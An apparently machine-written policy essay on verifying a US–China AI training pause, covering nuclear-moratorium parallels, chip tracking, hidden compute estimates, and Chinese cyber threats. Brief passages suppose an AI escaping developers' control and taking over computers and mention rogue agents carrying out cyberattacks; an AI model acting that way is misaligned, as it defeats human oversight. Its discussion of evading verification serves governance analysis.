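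By 1961 the US and Soviet militaries both wanted to resume nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a history of arms control under Kennedy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the moratorium delayed weapons development and endangered national security. Kennedy and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had misgivings about ending it. On 30 August the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests, and it began on 1 September.

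A week later, American intelligence analysts assessed Moscow's motives in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They thought the Soviet military's technical reasons for testing had grown over time, above all the need to develop missile defences. The Berlin crisis then gave Soviet leaders a political reason to display their strength. The analysts believed that early in 1961 Moscow had expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. By July or August this no longer looked likely, and the Soviet Union decided to go ahead anyway.

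If the analysts were right, the end of the moratorium looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, because in a stag hunt, evidence that the Americans were keeping to the moratorium should have reassured Moscow. The analysts were Americans guessing at Soviet thinking, but a Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, later gave a compatible explanation. He said the Soviet Union had resumed testing because the United States was ahead in weapons development and couldn't be allowed to keep that advantage.

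The Soviet tests were easy to detect. The White House announced the first one about 24 hours after Moscow said it would resume testing, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive. On the simple model, such a high chance of detection should have prevented the tests. It didn't, presumably because Moscow expected to be better off than under the moratorium even after the Americans responded, and even certain detection doesn't deter a state that expects this.

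Hidden preparations probably made resumption more attractive. Scoville, a US official whose estimate appears in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, thought the Soviet Union had worked on new designs since 1958 and prepared the logistics from the spring of 1961. It could therefore carry out more than 40 tests in two months. Fourteen of these had yields of about a megaton or more, almost half of all Soviet tests of that size up to then. The figures come from Kennedy's broadcast of 2 March 1962, which the White House published as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*. A long pause in AI training could be followed by a similar jump if design work continued while training stopped.

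The United States was slower to resume testing. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first took place in Nevada ten days later. The United States didn't test in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had. Some of Kennedy's advisers opposed atmospheric tests. Jerome Wiesner, his special assistant on science, thought they would be useful but that the country would be safe without them.

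Kennedy's view of the risks resembled the payoff model. In Papers Past's *Kennedy Prefers Treaty To Tests*, a March 1962 press report, he said that another round of tests by both sides would be very risky in the long run, but he had decided that holding back while others tested would be riskier. He concluded that the United States should "never" again offer "an uninspected moratorium". He said the country couldn't just keep its laboratories ready in case the other side cheated, because top scientists wouldn't concentrate on an experiment that might never happen.

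The governments eventually reached an agreement, but it covered less than the moratorium had. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit sites to determine whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. At one point an American negotiator suggested eight to ten visits a year, while Khrushchev would accept only two or three and later refused any.

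The treaty also let a country withdraw if another's nuclear test threatened its security. This made the threat to resume testing lawful, and may have made it easier for both governments to sign. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified records, pressure on both sides to test helped end the moratorium and shape the treaty. In August 1963, the month of the signing, American agencies began preparing a series of larger underground tests.

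### Where the comparison with AI fails

A country could gain much more by breaking an AI pause than the Soviet Union did by breaking the nuclear test moratorium. Kennedy said the Soviet tests had not in themselves made the Soviet Union superior in nuclear power. The tests had given Soviet scientists data to work on for the next two or three years, so the United States had time to respond. If AI systems could soon improve themselves without human help, a head start of a few months might be decisive.

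A secret training run could also harm the country that carried it out, because the AI might escape its developers' control and take over their computers. Nuclear tests spread fallout, but they didn't carry this risk. Governments that take the risk seriously have a reason not to cheat that Khrushchev didn't have.

Readiness should also be less of a problem. If a pause allowed inference, AI companies would keep their chips and engineers busy, so they could probably resume training faster than Kennedy's weapons laboratories could resume testing. That would make the threat to respond to cheating more believable. But a cheater could start just as quickly, without months of preparation at a remote test site that might reveal its plans.

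The largest difference is in detection. American instruments could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, but a training run happens inside a data centre and can look much like other computing. An underground test is a closer comparison, because outsiders might detect something without being able to tell what it was. In 1963, after almost five years of negotiation, the United States and the Soviet Union still couldn't agree on how to check for underground tests.

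## Could each side tell whether the other had resumed?

To find out whether a rival had resumed training, a government would need to know where the rival's AI chips are, whether the declared chips are training models or only running them, and whether the rival has undeclared chips. It would also want to know whether researchers were still finding ways to train better models with fewer chips, because each advance would make a secret project easier to hide. Inspectors could make some of these checks today. Others depend on equipment that engineers are still developing, and nobody has a reliable way to monitor research.

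Some checks don't need the rival's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres, and sorts them by how much the suspected country has to cooperate. Intelligence work needs little or no access, inspections need the country's consent, and some checks work only if governments have agreed on rules for the chips.

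### What inspectors could check now

New chips are the easiest to track. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. The machines depend on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore follow most new chips from the start.

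Chips already in use are harder to find. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and expensive equipment usually leaves a paper trail. But smuggled chips often don't, and Chinese companies have smuggled some of theirs. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a government expecting a pause might stockpile chips. It might also keep foreign inspectors out of its military data centres, even if it had nothing to hide.

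Chips could also report their own location, so inspectors wouldn't have to visit. But a chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before a rival could trust the locations they report.

It is harder to tell what a chip is doing, because the same chip can train a model one day and run it the next. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a more cautious Oxford report, makes pessimistic assumptions and concludes that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes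 uses special verification hardware installed in the data centres. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that researchers are already developing pilots, but nobody seems ready to use such a system on the scale an international pause would require.

Reinforcement learning makes this check harder because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which is inference. An inspector who looked only at the type of calculation could mistake much of this for ordinary customer use. It would be better to check that the chips were running one approved model whose weights never changed. Inspectors could rerun a sample of requests on their own hardware and compare the answers, allowing for small differences that arise even when nobody is cheating.

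Barnett suggests that if the equipment isn't ready, governments could, as a last resort, switch off their chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This is possible today, but it would stop inference as well as training, so AI companies would lose the revenue that makes a pause affordable. As a milder stopgap, the AI Futures Project suggests requiring American companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers until the government has written rules for resuming.

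Undeclared sites are easy to find if they are large enough for a normal frontier run. William Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, at a Texas data centre larger than Central Park. A country would struggle to hide a building that size or its electricity use.

A cheater might instead spread one training run across many small sites. Barnett lists several possible responses: an agreement could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, and intelligence agencies could search for the project directly. A competent government could probably disguise its data traffic, so the limit on unmonitored clusters would need to be low.

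Research on small systems is the hardest activity to check, because a researcher with a new idea may need very little equipment. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can advance the frontier, so colleagues might notice if a government recruited many of them for a secret programme. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and a state might not let foreigners question the staff of its classified projects. Interviews would also be much less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

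### Plan A: stop, then restart together

Three proposals combine these checks in different ways. AI 2040, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends the first, called Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China make an agreement in 2029. Both governments declare their compute and halt new training runs while they negotiate. They then move their chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", where each country's auditors can inspect the other's work. Other auditors watch the chip factories to make sure new chips go to the same sites.

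The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and customer records would lead investigators to most of the remaining chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post and a small part of the scenario, says the technology for monitoring whitesites would take one or two years to prepare. He has recently recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but also wants it to succeed.

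Plan A's threshold is a limit on what the models can do. In the early 2030s, existing companies resume training in the monitored data centres, and both governments raise the limit at the same time and by the same amount. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms but not their models' weights, and everyone can use the resulting AI systems. Training stops again in 2035, when models reach the level of top human experts. Researchers then use those models to work on alignment until training restarts in 2040.

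Under the plan, if one country breaks the agreement, neither keeps the computing capacity it built under the agreement. China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, within reach of the rival's military. If the agreement collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips before the rival could seize them. This would remove much of the hardware for a new race, but only if the owners kept their promises. If they didn't, the agreement would have helped build the data centres for a faster and more dangerous race.

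The AI Futures Project prefers a gradual restart to an indefinite halt, partly because treaties rarely last. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. A gradual restart also makes a secret project less valuable. A project with 100,000 hidden chips might overtake a frozen frontier, but it would matter little if both countries were openly using tens of millions of chips to advance that frontier.

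### The MIRI agreement: keep training small

Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by MIRI researchers, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances by banning training runs above a set amount of computation, research towards superintelligence, and research that made the agreement harder to verify. People could continue using today's models.

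The draft agreement would limit each unmonitored site to the computing power of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That many would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take almost 2,000 years to complete 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly the size of the largest training runs at that time, so the limit has a very large margin of safety at first. Countries would have to move larger clusters into monitored data centres, where equipment would check that nobody was using them for prohibited training.

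An international body would monitor compliance, according to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by one of the MIRI researchers. He discusses responding to violations with sanctions, or even by destroying the violator's AI infrastructure. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without the dangers the agreement is meant to prevent, so the parties would have to agree on when they had met that condition.

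The MIRI agreement's rule is simpler to enforce than Plan A's, since inspectors can measure computation more easily than capability, but the agreement depends more on controlling research. Its drafters believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but acknowledge that progress in AI would make it less effective. Barnett also warns that a dangerous model would be much harder to contain once trained. Training might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few could run the finished model, and nobody could prove that every copy was gone.

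### The hardwired pause: replace the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a third proposal, a "hardwired" pause that would build the restriction into the chips. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict operations needed for training and could be set to run only approved models. Some might have an approved model's weights permanently built in. Chips like that already exist, but few customers want them because developers replace their models so quickly, a problem that a pause would solve.

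A related idea, the "compute pause button", would modify chips to limit how much computation they can do or how many can work together. Governments would also track the chips, their components and their users.

The hardwired pause would last about 10 years and limit the type of chip rather than the size of each training run. Governments would register existing training chips, check that nobody was using them to train frontier models, and phase them out as replacements arrived. They would also have to monitor chip factories strictly throughout the pause. Scientists could still use training chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

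Under the proposal, a government that cheated would lose future cooperation, so each government would know that a short-term gain might lead to a larger loss later. As the gunslingers in Fearon's example show, this threat works only if the victim can still respond. Under a hardwired pause, the victim would become less able to respond as it retired its training chips. A country that broke the agreement openly would also need new training chips, and the governments that control the supply chain could make those hard to get.

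A lawful restart would be slow, because factories would need time to produce training chips again. Inspectors would probably notice the change in production months before any large training run began. The slow restart would make it harder for either side to surprise the other, but it would also delay the benefits of restarting.

The hardwired pause would still need the other checks. During the pause's first few years, the world would still be full of chips that can be used for training, and Fithian says the tools for verifying how owners use them are unfinished. Any chips a country hid would also become more valuable over time, because once everyone else had given theirs up, even a modest secret stock could be the largest training cluster in the world.

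### What a hidden 1.5% could do

China's industry ministry has reported a national computing stock of 1,882 exaflops, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. If inspectors missed 1.5% of that stock, about 28 exaflops would be hidden.

Converting this into a number of chips requires knowing how precise the calculations are, because chips do less precise ones faster. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that an earlier official figure, 788 exaflops for June 2025, was for 16-bit calculations. If the newer figure is too, 28 exaflops is equivalent to about 28,000 H100s.

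The next table compares this with the training of Astra, using Fithian's figures of 100,000 chips and four to six months. The last row uses Plan A's assumption that the world will have the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. Tao cites an estimate that China has roughly 15% of the world's AI compute. At that share, China would have the equivalent of about 30 million H100s.

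| China's stock | Total in H100s | Hidden 1.5% | Time to repeat Astra's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788,000 | 12,000 | 34 to 51 months |
| April 2026 | 1.9 million | 28,000 | 14 to 21 months |
| 2029, in Plan A's scenario | 30 million | 450,000 | about 1 month |

The times are probably too short, because OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips, which were probably faster than H100s. Still, the same percentage of hidden chips could be a minor problem in 2026 and a serious one in 2029. Starting an agreement earlier would mean fewer hidden chips, even if inspectors were no better at finding them.

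A hidden project that could repeat Astra's training wouldn't necessarily threaten Plan A, because repeating an old run is much easier than building something far beyond it. The AI Futures Project gives the secret project in its scenario about 500,000 H100s, close to the table's estimate, and calculates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (takeoff). But if both countries had frozen their models at about Astra's level, even a small advance past Astra would put the cheater ahead. The 1.5% is therefore more dangerous in a freeze than under Plan A's rising ceiling.

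The 98.5% estimate could also be wrong, and inspectors would struggle to test it because they would need to know how many chips China had in total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls this an unanswered question and tries to estimate the stock from chip purchases and, separately, from the compute Chinese models would need. If inspectors found only 90% of the April 2026 stock, the hidden part would be about 190,000 H100s, enough to repeat Astra's run in two or three months.

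### Better algorithms could help a secret project

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After one year of pause, the 28,000 hidden chips could match Astra in about 5 to 7 months at the slowest rate, instead of 14 to 21, and in 7 to 11 days at the fastest. This progress would also weaken MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. The 2,000-year run under that limit would still take about eight years after five years of progress at the slowest rate, but less than seven months after two years at the fastest.

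Those estimates describe years of rapid, well-funded research, and a pause should slow progress. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a secret project couldn't discover most improvements itself. It could still use published ones, though, and Plan A requires companies to publish them. The plan tries to limit the damage by making most of the permitted progress come from larger training runs, which a secret project couldn't copy.

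Another commenter thought Plan A should restrict the spread of research far more. He wanted researchers to have security clearances, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Someone pointed out in reply that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could use it without the other knowing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, also worried that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

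These replies weaken the objection for a pause of a few years, but they don't remove it for a long one. Alexander accepts that such agreements would become impossible once someone could train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's hardware. The hardwired proposal likewise says that the length of its pause would depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

### Inspections could expose secrets

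A government might refuse inspections because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten its security. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. Gan's model counts only the resources spent on monitoring, so it leaves out this risk. If the risk is large, an agreement would be harder to keep than his dates suggest.

Verification hardware could show whether a data centre had followed the rules without revealing its customers' data or a model's weights. Confirming that a chip has no power reveals even less. Plan A requires companies to share their algorithms anyway, which would make inspection easier, but American companies would have to give up one of their main advantages over Chinese ones.

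None of these answers works well for military sites. An intelligence agency that uses AI in its operations might refuse to let a rival attach equipment to its computers, or even to disclose where they are. Governments could exempt a small number of military chips, but every exempted chip would add to the hidden share. To enforce a limit on exemptions, inspectors would also need to know how many chips each site held.

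### Who decides when training can restart?

Both governments could see every chip and still disagree about whether a training run was allowed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having "no actual decision procedures" and calls it only half of a deal. The two countries are supposed to raise the ceiling together, but they might disagree about whether the next step is safe. If each had a veto, the more cautious government could keep the pause in place indefinitely, and the other might eventually leave the deal.

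*AI breakout time* suggests basing the limits of a pause on how long a skilled team would need to break out of it. This would give negotiators a number to discuss, and they could tighten the limits as chips and algorithms improved. In Gan's example, a pause is worth keeping only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months of cheating to catch up. But estimates of breakout time depend on the speed of algorithmic progress, and a factor of 3 would lead to very different limits than a factor of 60.

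Gan's results also suggest that Plan A's stop from 2035 to 2040 might not last. In his main example, the pause lasts only about 25 months, even if both countries do matching safety research and can verify it. A five-year stop would probably need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute than he assumes.

Whatever the threshold, the parties would have to announce a restart before it happened, not weeks later as OpenAI did in October. Inspectors would also have to check that a permitted run matched what its developer had declared. Amodo lists this as an aim of current verification research, in which researchers are trying to show that training follows agreed code and data.

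### Terms both capitals could accept

Plan A would turn a race that China is losing into an enforced tie, as Alexander notes, and would give Beijing a share of control over the world's supply of advanced chips. Washington might reject it for the same reasons. Trump seems unlikely to settle for a tie, and he has said that only China is happy about talk of a slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

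Not everyone in Washington agrees with him. NPR reports that Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, wants to negotiate a freeze with China on both training and releasing new models until the two governments can ensure that leading AI systems can't escape human control. Even a president who shared her view would need help. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A imagines a president who can quickly reorganise privately owned data centres and bind the country for a decade, but Congress would have to pass laws and provide money, and companies could challenge the plan in court.

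The companies would be divided. NPR found that smaller AI developers fear a freeze would lock in the advantage of whoever had the best model when it began. The hardwired proposal accepts that leading developers could become privileged monopolists, and says that regulation would have to stop them from exploiting their position.

The hardwired pause would also require difficult concessions. Phasing out training chips would eliminate most of the American advantage in training compute, which Beijing would welcome and Washington might not. China would have to trust a supply chain that depends heavily on companies in US-allied countries, and stop trying to make its own training chips just as it was becoming less dependent on foreign ones.

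Inspections might be the harder concession for China, given Beijing's concern for data sovereignty. Equipment that revealed only whether a site was training a model might be easier to accept than Plan A's much more open arrangement.

The two countries could combine inspections with a compromise on trade. If engineers could make inference-only chips that were hard to modify, the United States might sell them to China without greatly increasing China's ability to train frontier models. China would get more computing power for its economy while the United States kept its restrictions on training chips. American officials would still worry about China using the extra inference for cyberattacks or AI research, so they would probably insist that the chips run only approved models.

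The two governments could start working on verification before agreeing on any of this. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. Testing equipment together wouldn't commit either country to a pause, but it would give both a better idea of what inspectors could detect and what each country would have to reveal.

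## Has China threatened to sabotage American AI facilities?

China does not appear to have publicly threatened to sabotage American AI facilities, either to stop a training run or to punish the United States for restarting one after a pause. By early December 2026, the threats its officials had made in disputes over AI seemed to be about trade. The United States accuses Chinese hackers of preparing to disrupt its power, water and transport systems, but it usually links those preparations to a possible war over Taiwan.

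To use a threat to keep American training stopped, China would have to tell Washington what it would do and what would trigger it. China wouldn't have to tell anyone else, so the lack of a public threat doesn't rule out a private one.

### Threats about trade

On 17 November 2026, China's Foreign Ministry condemned new American rules that make it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China would "take necessary steps" to protect its rights and interests, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The quoted remarks do not specify the steps, but the dispute was about export licences, and governments usually respond to trade restrictions with restrictions of their own.

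The Commerce Ministry had made a more specific threat in July. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, and Treasury secretary Bessent had warned of sanctions. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington imposed sanctions, investigations or trade restrictions on Chinese AI companies, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. The threat was clearly conditional on American sanctions rather than American training.

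Readers can infer little from the wording of these threats, because Chinese ministries use it for very different subjects. In July the Commerce Ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" to defend China's interests. The Foreign Ministry had used the same phrase in April 2025 about defending China against cyberattacks, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025). The phrase could equally mean sabotage, a tariff or better firewalls.

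### A warning in Geneva

Chinese officials may have come closer to threatening sabotage in private. In December 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss cybersecurity. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's Foreign Ministry, had indicated at the meeting that intrusions into the networks of American ports, water utilities, airports and other targets resulted from US military support for Taiwan.

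Wang and his colleagues never directly said that China was responsible, according to the Journal passage quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. A former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", according to another passage reproduced in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025). Most of the American delegation still took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. The reported remarks did not concern AI.

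The Chinese government denied the story the day after it appeared, according to Global Times' *'Distortion of facts': Chinese FM refutes report claiming Beijing behind cyberattacks* (2025). Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the Journal's report "complete disinformation". He then complained about American cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure and US military cooperation with Taiwan on cyber operations, and urged Washington to avoid "miscalculation". At the United Nations in March, between the meeting and the leak, Wang had rejected American accusations of hacking (*MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei Exercised Right* (2025)).

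These denials are weak evidence about what Wang meant, since a government may hint at something partly so that it can deny it later. The Journal's account is also weak, because it relies on anonymous Americans' interpretations of ambiguous remarks, and people who already suspected China might have mistaken a complaint about Taiwan for an admission.

If the delegation understood Wang correctly, China has been willing to connect its hacking to a political demand. It might do so again over AI, but Taiwan is a very different case. Beijing regards the island as part of China and has said for decades that it might take it by force, but has made no comparable claim about American data centres. The Chinese government might accept similar risks to stop an American training run if it expected the run to leave China permanently behind, but Chinese policymakers seem to think that AI takeoff is a long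 way off.

The public learned about the Geneva meeting only because someone disclosed it four months later. A private warning about AI could stay secret for at least that long.

### What the hackers can reach

A group that Western governments and companies call Volt Typhoon, and describe as sponsored by the Chinese state, carried out many of the intrusions behind that meeting. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's campaign to mid-2021, when it began breaking into critical infrastructure on the US mainland and on Guam, a Pacific island with important American bases. In May 2023, the United States and its closest intelligence partners issued a joint advisory about the group, and Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that Volt Typhoon was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

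American officials now speak more bluntly about Chinese hacking in general. In October 2026, Chris Butera of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in critical infrastructure, including the systems that control physical equipment, "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing". His remarks, reported in ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat*, accompanied an advisory about a Chinese company that US agencies accuse of helping state-backed hackers.

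Removing Volt Typhoon has been difficult. In December 2023, the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used, but the group was already building another. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, described the replacement on 28 October 2026. The hackers hid behind constantly changing chains of other people's routers and office equipment, and in several cases they deleted or altered records of their activity, according to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026).

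The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims. Most of the targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, and the hackers focused heavily on Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen believes the hackers were preparing to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. Its lead researcher warned that the findings don't cover all of the group's activity, so nobody outside the group can say exactly what it could disrupt.

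Some of these targets could matter to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in California, and OpenAI probably trained Astra in Texas. Two anonymous sources told the news site Nextgov that the hackers had also targeted Energy Department facilities over the past year, and that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon. Data centres need electricity, so a hacker who broke into a utility might be able to interrupt a training run without breaking into the AI company.

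But the Chinese hackers more likely chose these targets for their military value. California, Texas and Hawaii all have large military bases, and the Energy Department runs nuclear weapons laboratories as well as supercomputers. The named victims include IT firms, but no AI developer or training site appears to be among them. The hackers may still have access to services that AI companies depend on, even if they didn't choose them for that reason.

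China denies that Volt Typhoon works for it. In October 2024, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning cited Chinese reports that the group is "in fact an international ransomware group", and that Americans had blamed China partly to get more money from Congress (*Spokesperson's Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024)). This explanation fits poorly with the group's years of trying to avoid notice, since ransomware gangs make money by announcing themselves and demanding payment.

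China's Defence Ministry has instead accused the United States of doing what it accuses others of. Its spokesman called the United States the main source of cyberattacks against China, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The reports of Anthropic engineers helping the National Security Agency (NSA) with offensive operations, presumably against China and Iran, make that complaint more plausible, but they don't weaken the evidence against Volt Typhoon.

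Even if American officials are right about both the access and its purpose, having access is not the same as threatening to use it. Militaries prepare for many operations that their governments never order. China also has a reason to keep quiet about what it can reach, because a specific warning would help American defenders work out where to look.

### The November outages

Outages in mid-November 2026 showed how easily people can mistake an accident for an attack. Within about a week, they grounded flights across the United States and affected banks, Microsoft services and the NSA's classified network. On 18 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that the outages were separate, were caused by maintenance and technical changes, and were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". He accepted that the timing raised fair questions, according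 to Anews' *US intelligence director says recent service outages not state-sponsored attack* (2026).

The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, likewise told the committee that there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity (CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*). The aviation regulator traced one nationwide halt to newly installed routers that flooded its network. Two anonymous sources attributed most of the wider outages to a rush to fix software flaws with AI, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

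The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, thought so many failures in a few days were "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation by 1 December. His request was reasonable, but a suspicious coincidence isn't evidence against China, and no American official appears to have attributed the outages to China. If a data centre failed soon after a pause ended, investigators would also have to determine whether it was sabotage or coincidence, and much more would depend on the answer.

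### Spies need the laboratories to keep working

There is far more evidence of China copying American AI than of China trying to stop it. The Korea Times reports that in September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. Distilling a model requires only a customer account, so these efforts are almost no evidence of whether China could shut down an American data centre.

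Espionage by hacking is more relevant because hackers can use the same access for spying and sabotage. In 2025 the United States and its allies accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of breaking into networks around the world to collect sensitive data, in the campaign known as Salt Typhoon. China dismissed this accusation too as politically motivated disinformation (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies* (2025)). If investigators found similar intruders in an AI company's network, they would have good reason to worry that the intruders could delete or corrupt files as well as steal them.

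They would still not know that China intended sabotage. A spy benefits when the target keeps producing things worth stealing, and sabotage would probably interrupt the supply and expose the spy. Stopping American training would also deprive Chinese companies of the advantage they get from following closely behind American ones. That loss would matter less to the Chinese government if it thought the next American model would be decisive, or if American companies had stopped letting outsiders use their best models.

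### What Washington wanted to discuss in September

Before the September summit, the United States planned to talk to China about AI-directed cyberattacks, which AI systems carry out or help to carry out. These are a different problem from attacks on AI facilities, although a state could use an AI-directed cyberattack against such a facility. Stan (2026), in *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, describes curbing AI-directed cyberattacks as the top item on the American list, according to people familiar with the preparations. The subject was on the agenda because of the Hugging Face attack and other incidents with rogue agents.

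Reuters reported that the American proposal would ask AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could stop an attack from spreading. Beijing wanted to use the meeting to reopen discussion of chip controls. These accounts rely on anonymous sources, and a White House official denied a report that a separate AI meeting was planned for mid-September. Nothing in the accounts suggests that either side wanted a promise not to sabotage the other's data centres.

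Such a promise would have to address the access that hackers already have. In *Cyber Redlines and China*, Vish (2026) argued in May, before Trump met Xi in Beijing, that the effort to remove Chinese hackers from American infrastructure should start at that meeting. She expected Xi to raise Taiwan but not the hackers. The incident channel announced in September wouldn't remove them, though officials might be able to use it to ask about a suspicious failure.

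### An American proposal to prepare for strikes on China

The most detailed recent public proposal to attack a rival's AI facilities comes from an American and targets Chinese facilities. It appears in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report published on 27 August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, works at CNAS and was a national security official in the Obama administration. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks.

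Stokes wants the US government to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He wants it to consider options including diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China had finished building the system. If China developed AGI first, he thinks the United States should be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology. At an online event in September, he said the Defense Department, the NSA and other agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify such actions.

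Stokes recognises that strikes could lead to a general war, and also recommends diplomatic channels with China. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, thinks strikes should be ruled out because of that risk. He said that striking data centres because of what they might be used for later would be "the height of recklessness".

The CNAS report itself gives two reasons for hesitation. First, it argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. If that is right, the United States would often have time to respond to a Chinese breakthrough in less dangerous ways. Second, the report warns that AGI might not arrive at one observable moment, so a president could order a strike too early or on the wrong project.

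Stokes's proposal isn't American policy, and its trigger is a Chinese lead in AGI, not a broken pause. It is even less a statement of Chinese intentions. The same is true of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, and of AI 2040, in which data centres are built within reach of the rival's military. Their expectations of how a Chinese government would behave may be well founded, but Chinese officials don't necessarily share them.

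Officials in Beijing could likewise mistake Stokes's report for a threat from Washington. The report is not official US policy, but a cautious Chinese planner might still prepare for the strike it describes, especially if the Pentagon and the NSA took his advice and began collecting the intelligence needed for one.

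## How much could sabotage delay a restarted training run?

Sabotage is only worth its risks if it delays the rival's AI for long enough to matter. A cyberattack on one site could delay a developer by a few hours to perhaps a year, though there seems to be no public case of one stopping a frontier run. Physical attacks on most of a country's AI chips might delay its AI development by a few years, according to a 2026 model, but they would be acts of war.

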